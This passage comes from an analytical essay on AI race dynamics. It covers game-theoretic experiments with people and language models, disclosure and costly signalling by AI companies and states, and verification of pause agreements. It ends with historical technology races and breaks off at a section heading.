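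Which game the players are in depends on the maximum risk. The table applies the study's payoff formulas to players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Safe alone | Game | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
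| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

People chose Unsafe equally often at 90% and at 60%. If they had followed these payoffs, they would have chosen it much less often at 90%, where they needed much less trust in their rival. Fernández Domingos and Han planned this comparison in advance. They added the 10% group later, and the difference between it and the other two groups is only just statistically significant.

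Players knew exactly how much money their rival stood to win, so misperceiving that prize is unlikely to explain why they raced. They still had to guess what the rival would do. More than half of their choices were Unsafe even in the two stag hunts, which fits the theoretical point that common knowledge of the payoffs does not guarantee restraint.

### Fear of falling behind, or a taste for risk?

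Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often. One small gamble measures someone's attitude to risk only roughly, but a strong effect would probably have shown up.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing it would have had about a 70% chance.

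The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player behind took more risks. Each step of lead lowered the leader's chance of choosing Unsafe, for example from 50% to 43%. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead took slightly more risks. Across all situations combined, there was no clear relationship between a player's position and risk-taking. Choosing Unsafe also puts players in the lead, so it is hard to tell whether their position influenced their choices or resulted from them.

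Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. In a second analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, neither the rival's last move nor the size of the lead is statistically significant. A player who copies an Unsafe rival may be afraid of losing, retaliating, or doing what they have decided is normal in the game. After the race, players answered a survey question about what they had expected their rival to do, but the public data don't include their answers.

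### The evolutionary model

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which players use one of four strategies. Two of them are Always Safe and Always Unsafe. A "Conditionally Safe" player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move, and a "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" player starts with Unsafe and then does the same. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another player's and copies the other's strategy with probability

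1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

Here β measures how strongly players tend to copy successful strategies. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random. In the long run, the successful strategies become common.

When β is 2, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that opens with Unsafe dominates at 60%, and Conditionally Safe dominates at 90%. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can play Unsafe once, copy its Safe moves from then on, and win by half a step with hardly any risk. At 90%, a Conditionally Safe player that meets an Unsafe one ends up half a step behind, which helps it because only winners can suffer a setback, though being second would not protect a developer in a real AI catastrophe.

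With β at 2, the model predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups, which is far from what people did. The model fits the data best when β is 0.01. At that value, a strategy earning 50 units more than another has only a 62% chance of being copied. An even mix of the four strategies would produce 50% Unsafe choices, so a model with this much randomness was likely to come close to the human figures anyway. The fit shows that conditional strategies could explain the behaviour, but it is weak evidence that they do.

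### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), seven language models played the same game, each racing against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
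| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time over the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. Opus 5's choices depended on risk more than any other player's. It almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

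GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average closely, but the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people did, predicted very little of what the model did. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people most in this respect, although it was much more careful. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play and found people's games in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

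The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In another set of prompts, the executive believed either that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that they gain only at each other's expense. This comes close to varying a belief about the race, but Pham and colleagues report no results for these prompts.

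It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. If a developer or government used models like these to predict what a rival would do, the predictions would reflect the model and the prompt more than the rival.

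### Games with expert players

Earlier work gave people more detailed roles in a game called *Intelligence Rising*, where teams act as the United States, China and large technology companies while AI advances. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some of them secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

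Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team broke the agreement. No team ever delayed deploying such an AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Some teams paused at an earlier stage, which often prevented a catastrophe.

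These games are good for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's AI, but much less useful for estimating how often real rivals would cheat. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to break the agreement, which may have led some players to consider cheating when they otherwise wouldn't have. The game also ended within hours, so a team that cheated on the last turn never had to deal with its partners again.

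Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that the facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study. The facilitators filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence relies on their memory.

Who plays which role matters most for studying misperception. Most of the games took place in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and players were more comfortable in Western roles. When a British student plays the Chinese government, the choices reflect what the student thinks Chinese leaders want, so the game can reproduce a second-order misperception without anyone noticing.

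### Correcting beliefs about other people

None of these studies changed what players believed about a rival's values. Experiments on climate change have changed similar beliefs, because many people underestimate how many others want action.

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, surveyed 8,000 American adults. 79% thought Americans should try to fight global warming, but the average guess of this share was only 61%. In an experiment, 6,000 of them each divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of the choices. People who learned the true figure gave $16 more than those who did not, an increase of about 6%. The effect was largest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous. The researchers measured donations in the same survey, so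 the result does not show how long the effect lasts.

In a German experiment, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues showed half of 2,801 people a page of real poll results, including one that 84% of Germans thought their government was doing too little to protect the climate (*Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*). Two weeks later, 2,019 participants answered again. Those who had seen the polls still gave higher estimates of public support, but their own attitudes and plans had hardly changed.

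Later research also found a gap between what people say and what they do. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports on surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they had the chance. Telling people in later surveys that 68% were willing to give made them more likely to say they would give, but did not noticeably change what they gave.

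Of these studies, a 2019 one by Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley comes closest to an international rivalry. According to Barnfield and colleagues, Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement with China after learning that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. The result is encouraging, but participants learned what the Chinese public believed about the climate, not whether the Chinese government would keep its promises.

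### From the public to a few rivals

The German experiment is some evidence that a corrected belief about others can last. But its participants had little reason to doubt a poll of their own country, while a rival would have much more reason to doubt what Chinese or American leaders said about their own intentions. Officials also base their beliefs on intelligence reports and years of experience, so a single page of information would probably do less to change their minds.

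The effects on an AI race could still be large, even though the effects on climate action are small. One person's donation makes almost no difference to the climate, whatever others do, so learning that 79% of Americans want action instead of 61% barely changes what a donation achieves. In a stag hunt between two rivals, by contrast, a government with a trust threshold of 30% should change its policy if new evidence raises its trust from 25% to 35%, but not if it raises it from 5% to 15%. Average effects across thousands of people could easily hide a response like this.

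The gap between people's stated willingness to donate and their actual donations is a more worrying result for AI. Executives who say they would slow down if others did are in much the same position as the 37% who said they would donate. Correcting a rival's belief about what these executives say could leave the rival overestimating what they would do.

The two sides might also respond differently to the same information. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* found that correcting beliefs about others slightly raised support for climate policy in countries with loose social norms but not in those with strict ones. This difference did not hold under a stricter statistical test.

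### A direct test

An experiment could test the claim about misperception directly by varying what rivals want separately from what each thinks the other wants. Researchers could assign each player one of two types, with the payoffs below.

| Player's type | Both restrain | Races alone | Both race | Restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | £5 | £4 | £2 | £0 |
| Eager | £5 | £8 | £4 | £0 |

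An eager player does better by racing whatever the rival does, while a cautious player does better by showing restraint if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. The researchers then draw pairs from one of two pools, in which either 80% or 20% of players are cautious. Each player learns which pool the rival comes from, but not the rival's type. The researchers can therefore give two cautious players good reason to trust or distrust each other without lying to them.

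Each player would first estimate how likely the rival is to be cautious and how likely it is to hold back from racing, and would earn money for accurate estimates. Some pairs would then learn nothing more. In other pairs, one player would privately learn whether the rival is cautious, both players would privately learn this about each other, or both would see a joint announcement. Each player would then choose whether to race.

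If misperception causes races, two cautious players from the second pool should mostly race when they learn nothing and hold back much more often after the announcement. Two eager players should race in every condition. If private messages to both players reduced racing less than the announcement did, that would suggest common knowledge matters. If the players' estimates changed but their choices did not, as happened in Germany, correcting beliefs would look much less promising. The experiment would also measure how often a cautious player starts to race after learning that its rival is eager, which is one way disclosure could do harm.

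About 100 pairs in each condition would be enough to detect a rise in joint restraint from 40% to 60%. Retesting the same pairs two weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. In a harder version, players would describe their own type and could lie, since real rivals have no experimenter to vouch for them. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with former American and Chinese officials, each playing for their own country, so that participants wouldn't have to imagine the role.

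## What could rivals disclose, and when would it be believed?

In an experiment, researchers can vouch for what they tell each player, but companies and governments have to describe themselves, and their rivals know they gain from making a good impression. A disclosure helps only if it concerns a belief that affects the race and the rival has some reason to accept it.

Askell and colleagues propose four ways for AI companies to make cooperation more likely, and two involve disclosure. Companies can correct harmful misconceptions about AI development and open more of their own development to oversight. The other two are working together on shared research problems and strengthening incentives to meet safety standards.

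Sharing safety information in steps is safer than sharing it all at once. Suppose that sharing everything it knows about safety would leave a company 10 worse off if its competitor shared nothing, and 5 better off if the competitor did the same. The company should share it all at once only if it is at least 67% sure that the competitor will reciprocate. If it shares a tenth at a time and stops when the competitor does, it risks losing only 1 at the start. It then needs to be only 17% sure, assuming the competitor reciprocates either always or never. Even if the competitor reciprocated nine times and cheated on the tenth, the company would end up 3.5 better off. But this works only for information that can be divided up, so a company whose lead comes from a single algorithm couldn't safely share that algorithm in steps.

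Companies and governments could reveal four main kinds of information.

| What an actor reveals | Belief it could change | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimates of AI's benefits and dangers | What AI is worth, and what the actor thinks it is worth | It may exaggerate the dangers to slow others down, or the benefits to raise money. |
| Its willingness to slow down if others do | Whether it would restrain | An actor determined to win would say the same. |
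| Its finances and governance | What its leaders gain by winning, and who could stop them | Accounts do not show a desire for power, and governance rules can change. |
| Its capabilities | How far ahead it is, and how soon it might win | It may hide its best system or pick a flattering test. |

Hidden capabilities can undermine an agreement even between companies that fully understand each other's wishes, because one could secretly build a lead, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

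### What AI companies have disclosed

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list of signatories from that day has 1,134 names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

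The statement came close to creating common knowledge, because employees of each company could see that people at the others had signed. But the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, and someone could sign without ever expecting to use it. On the first day, almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. If they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, the people who gave their names were taking a risk, which makes those signatures better evidence. Most employees do not decide how fast their company moves, although a company would struggle to race without them.

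OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes its view that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it, which does not commit OpenAI to anything now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might be necessary but that no company could afford to slow down alone. Companies would be just as reluctant to slow down alone in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma, but only in a stag hunt would learning that the others were willing be enough for each company to slow down.

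Employees of Google and OpenAI tried more directly to change second-order beliefs in an open letter about military AI. They accused the American government of pressing each company to drop its ethical limits by making it fear that the other would give in. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they reasoned that this pressure would fail once each company knew the other's position. Their letter could help only if employees were willing to hold out together, since learning a competitor's position doesn't reduce this fear if the competitor is ready to give in.

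OpenAI began to publish figures in November, when Pachocki released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means a better model. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their AI.

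On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and described this as "responding in kind".

The exchange resembles step-by-step disclosure, since OpenAI published first and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Pachocki also acknowledged a drawback, that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But a company might also publish its progress to impress investors, so the figures are weak evidence of willingness to slow down.

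Loss figures are also hard to compare because each company measures loss on its own private code. And loss leaves out what a model learns in later training. The Rupture Brief notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss (about 0.904) but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index used by Anthropic. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

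Altman and Brockman's essay may contain stronger evidence. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to accept that disadvantage, although it might still pause to repair a faulty system. As The Rupture Brief points out, the essay names no outside verifier, so a competitor has to trust OpenAI's account.

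Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports three other measurements: how much of the company's AI research is performed by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The last is the most useful test of restraint. If a company said it had slowed down but still used half its computing power to make models more capable, an accurate breakdown would reveal this. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on a slower pace, and it planned to have outside evaluators monitor the numbers from inside the company.

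Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public revealed more about its leaders' incentives. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so a competitor has more reason to believe it than a blog post. Fortune reported that a trust elects most of the board, and that the trust's members may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their voting power.

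A competitor could conclude that the founders stand to gain less money than the value of their shares suggests but would keep all of their power. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders to make the company race, so shareholder pressure would be a poor excuse for refusing to slow down. But those shareholders also could not force the founders to keep a promise of restraint.

None of these disclosures includes an estimate of how much better it would be to come first than second, and beliefs about that difference matter most in several of the formal models. An auditor could check a company's records of what its past leads were worth, but not its forecast of what the next one will be worth.

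### The incentive to look well-meaning

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) studies beneficence signalling, the ways developers show others that their work is good for society. These include public statements and anything else a company visibly does or avoids doing, whether or not it means to communicate.

Suppose two companies adopt the same ethical principles, one sincerely and the other to please customers and regulators. Rosenstock argues that outsiders cannot tell them apart by their intentions, which nobody can observe. Even sincere principles may be a poor guide to a company's behavior, since the people who wrote them may not control what it does under pressure.

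A signal is more informative if it is hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot easily copy the leap. Poisonous frogs warn off predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have them too. If a signal is easy to fake, making senders give up something to send it can also make it more informative, as long as honest senders can still do so.

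Rosenstock describes a model in which players who have cheated can apologise to show that they intend to cooperate in future. If apologies reduce the apologiser's payoff or are hard to fake, cooperation can spread despite insincere apologies. But the players have to interact often enough, and some have to risk accepting an apology before they know whether it is sincere. Two AI companies that release several models a year might interact often enough, but two governments that expect one decisive breakthrough might not.

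Companies can also mislead without lying, for example by publishing a good score on one test and leaving out a bad score on a related one. Vague words make this easier. A company that promises to "pace" development can gradually change what it means by that, much as a shopkeeper who sells rice by the "unit" can gradually shrink the unit. A promise not to train a model with more than a stated amount of computing power is harder to reinterpret, so a company that broke it would be more likely to lose trust.

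Even a precise measure, honestly reported, can stop working once companies have a reason to score well on it. This is Goodhart's law, and Rosenstock illustrates it with a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Kaplan similarly worries that companies could stay within a limit on loss and make their models more capable through reinforcement learning instead. Several different measures would be harder to game than one.

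Baliga and Sjöström showed that cheap talk can sometimes prevent an arms race, but only because some governments in their model prefer to admit that they are tough. An AI company that wants customers, staff and lenient regulators rarely has a reason to do that.

### A state that is about to win

Governments may face a harder version of the problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a state is about to gain a decisive lead through AI, and its rival may attack first because it fears the state will abuse that lead. The state is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing from domination, or aggressive. It can send a signal before the rival decides whether to attack.

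Suppose each side would lose 3 in a war, and the rival would lose 10 if the leading state abused its lead. An aggressive leading state would gain 8 from the abuse, and peace without abuse is worth zero to everyone. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of abuse is above 30%, because its expected loss from staying at peace would then be more than the 3 it would lose in a war.

The state can try to reassure its rival by incurring four kinds of cost. The first two examples in the table come from research on how countries show that they would defend an ally.

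| Kind of cost | Example | When the state pays | Does it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Building a military base abroad | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Maintaining the base | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tied hands | A public promise | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least 8 |
| Reducible cost | A deposit with a third party | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | Yes, if the deposit is at least 8 |

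Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early war. A restrained state would bear a sunk cost of up to 3 for peace, which is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive state would bear up to 11, because peace saves it the same 3 and lets it gain 8 later. The aggressive state would therefore match any sunk cost the restrained state was willing to bear. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

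Kydd considers Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War effective signals. Giving up the means of aggression, as Gorbachev did, is a greater loss for an aggressor than for anyone else, which is not true of spending money while keeping a decisive lead.

A state can instead tie its hands by promising not to abuse its lead and accepting a penalty if it breaks the promise. If the penalty is 5, an aggressive state would make the promise, break it and still gain 3 overall, so the rival learns nothing from the promise. If the penalty is 8 or more, even an aggressive state has no reason to break its promise. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can safely leave them alone.

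Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because both types send the same signal. The rival never learns which type it faces, but because of the penalty, it does not need to know. In a separating equilibrium, the types send different signals, so the rival learns which type it faces. Separation is impossible with the payoffs above, because an aggressive state that refused to promise would reveal itself and suffer a war, while promising would give it a payoff of at least zero.

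Separation becomes possible if an aggressive state would also suffer from leaving its lead unused, perhaps because it is convinced that its rival would catch up and dominate it. Suppose leaving the lead unused would lower its payoff by 4, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 12. If it promised, its payoff would be −4 whether or not it kept its word. War would give it −3, so it refuses to promise. The rival learns from this that the state is aggressive, and attacks. A state that wants peace should therefore care more about making abuse unprofitable than about revealing its type.

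### Making a promise strong enough

The penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh the gains from domination, and ordinary penalties may not. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country seemed to benefit. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by cooperating less in future, but a state with a decisive lead might no longer need their cooperation. A fine that looks enormous today could also be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

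A state that leaves a deposit loses it by breaking its promise, whether or not anyone disapproves. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, unlike money, which the United States would eventually want back. It might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

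Governments can also change. If peace depends on the rival trusting a restrained government, the rival in the example should attack once it sees more than a 30% chance that the government will turn aggressive before gaining its lead. A promise backed by a penalty of 8 would also restrain an aggressive successor, unless the successor valued domination at more than 8, although *Demonstrating Restraint* treats a change of government as a danger for promises backed by penalties too. Regular diplomacy can help a little, because each renewed assurance is some evidence that the government's aims have not changed.

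A state could go further and make abuse impossible, for instance with weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or with AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. The rival would also have to believe that the systems it knew about had these limits and that no secret systems existed. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track most of the large computing centres in the country.

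All of this assumes a rival that is certain the lead is coming. A less certain rival needs less reassurance. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that AI can provide a decisive lead, an 80% chance that this state will get it and a 60% chance that the state would then abuse it. Multiplying these gives a 38% risk of abuse, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy, new laws and a modest deposit lowered the 60% to 45%, the risk would fall to 29% and the rival would hold back. Several measures can therefore bring the risk below the threshold together, even if none is convincing alone.

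### Checking what a rival does

A rival's actions are easier to verify than its beliefs. Training an advanced model takes chips, electricity and staff, and inspectors can count chips or audit a data centre. Beliefs leave no such evidence and can change overnight. If an organisation's leaders disagree, it may not have one shared belief to disclose.

Verification can also support restraint between governments that would cheat if they could. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that agree to stop making their AI more capable and to continue safety research. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust would not be enough, because each country would gain by cheating even if it expected the other to comply. In Gan's example, each country's payoffs before the cost of monitoring are as follows.

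| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts development and both get 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, a country that cheats can expect about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as if it had complied. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about a third of attempts in time to remove the incentive to cheat. The other two-thirds or so would still succeed, so a government that could not tolerate even one successful breach would need much more monitoring.

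Inspection gets harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power. At the start, a follower six months behind needs 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months, so inspectors have to find violations faster. Both countries will pay for this only while it costs less than they gain from the pause. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and having both countries do the same verified safety research extends it to 25.5. If the leader needs a month to restart after an alarm, the limit falls to 14.8 months.

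More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement could not begin.

Beliefs about the prize still affect these results. Gan sets the value of strategic control at 4. If both governments mistakenly put it at 6, cheating would look more tempting relative to joint restraint, and by Gan's formulas the agreement would last about 12 months instead of 18.9. Correcting a first-order misperception could therefore prolong an agreement even with inspectors in place.

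Each country must also believe that the other would respond to cheating. In the example it would, since a renewed race is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth only 0.6. But in a more dangerous scenario that Gan considers, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than restart it. No amount of monitoring could then deter cheating until safety research had made a race less dangerous, which takes about six months.

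The dates are illustrative because Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs rather than estimating them. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they sometimes did, a country might restart a race against a rival that had kept its word.

### Promises that depend on the rival

A company can promise to slow down on the condition that its competitors make the same promise and an outsider can check that they keep it. If any competitor refuses, the promise binds nobody, so a company risks little by signing. The promise does not require any company to prove that it is well-meaning.

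A company that expected a race without an agreement would want to sign one it thought would work if it was in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but not if it was in deadlock. Willingness to sign could therefore distinguish deadlock from the other two games, which executives' speeches cannot do reliably. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the company might doubt that the checks would work.

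The promise also needs a trigger that everyone can see. If companies promise to slow down "when AI becomes too dangerous", each company decides for itself when that is, and one that sees huge benefits may never decide that the time has come. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes test results as the trigger. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers hear about it and pause too. The companies have to agree on the tests beforehand, but they can still disagree about what AI is worth.

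Pachocki's limits would work similarly. A measured level of loss would trigger them, and continuing would depend on progress in monitoring. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki had already called in September for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Enforcement matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, because even a company that had signed sincerely would be tempted to cheat.

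### Competition law and secrecy

Competition law generally forbids companies to agree to restrict output or delay products, because such agreements usually harm customers. A joint pause or an exchange of release plans could look like such an agreement. That suspicion would be understandable, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

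Companies could reduce the legal risk by each adopting a limit independently, but then they would have no agreement to enforce. A government could impose the limit instead, which is one reason for employees to address their statement to Washington. For disclosure alone, an independent auditor could collect each company's figures and publish only whether it had stayed within the limit. Competitors would learn enough about its restraint without seeing its costs or plans.

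Secrecy is a greater obstacle between governments. A full list of data centres would help a country prove that it had no hidden project, but a rival could also use the list to choose what to sabotage. Access to an AI model could reveal how to build a better one. Gan's model leaves out these security risks, so real governments might not be willing to pay for as much monitoring as the example suggests. They could limit inspectors to counting chips and reporting violations, but each government would then have to trust the inspectors and their equipment.

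## When does disclosure make a race worse?

Even an honest disclosure that the rival believes may speed up the race. Much depends on whether an actor discloses its capability (how advanced its AI is), a danger it has found, or its values (what it hopes to gain from AI and how badly it wants to win). Values are the most relevant to misperceived benefits, but the main formal models of harmful disclosure cover only capability and danger. Bostrom (2017) drew similar distinctions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial, but was less sure about some other kinds of openness.

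### Revealing who is ahead

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models what happens when states learn each other's capability. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

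But here the better performer does not always win. A state whose performance is better by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning, and if m is 10, it gives 88%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then does more to improve a state's chances.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: states know neither state's capability, only their own (private information), or both states' (public information). Moving from private to public information has two opposing effects, which the table shows in the limit where the better performer always wins. Capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and enmity, which measures how much a state minds losing to its rival, is 0.9.

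| Capabilities of the two states | Winner's safety if each knows only its own | Winner's safety if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 1.3 and 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

A leader that knows its rival is far behind can be completely safe, but if it learns that its rival is close, it has to give up almost all of its safety to stay ahead. Secrecy is dangerous in the last row, where a state that knows it is weak takes large risks because it does not know that its rival is even weaker.

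Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. For the same capabilities and enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that public information is safer when m is below 6 and private information when it is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 gives about a 77% chance of winning. Evenly matched states are the most sensitive to decisiveness, because a small cut in safety changes their odds of winning the most. They quickly become more careful as the race becomes less decisive, while a weak state that knows only its own capability changes its behaviour more slowly. States that know no capabilities, even their own, are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

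Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be. Roussel and colleagues' model uses the same formula for the chance of winning, with 1/σ in place of m, so the σ values discussed earlier, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. If the crossover in an AI race were also at 6, that difference would be enough to turn a harmful disclosure of capability into a helpful one.

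### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to several historical races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it could not catch up. The US Air Force already thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans hurried to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

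Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing its true capability. That is doubtful, because the United States learned the truth in 1961 yet had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

Sputnik is a better example of disclosure between close rivals. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957. He then sped it up, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. Sputnik clearly accelerated the race. But satellites posed little danger to the rest of the world, so the case is weak evidence about whether states would accept a higher risk of catastrophe.

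South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990. No rival raced to match it, although nobody can be sure that a rival would have done so if it had known about the program.

Secrecy can also start a race. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". But the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat was clear, so correcting the original belief might not have stopped it.

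A state that learns it is far behind may not relax. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, finds that China loosened its AI rules to help its companies catch up with American ones, and that it tends to reassert control when it feels strong. China may have thought the gap was small enough to close, and much of this control is ideological, but the pattern is still a reason to doubt that proof of a large American lead would make China more careful.

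### Warnings that speed up a rival

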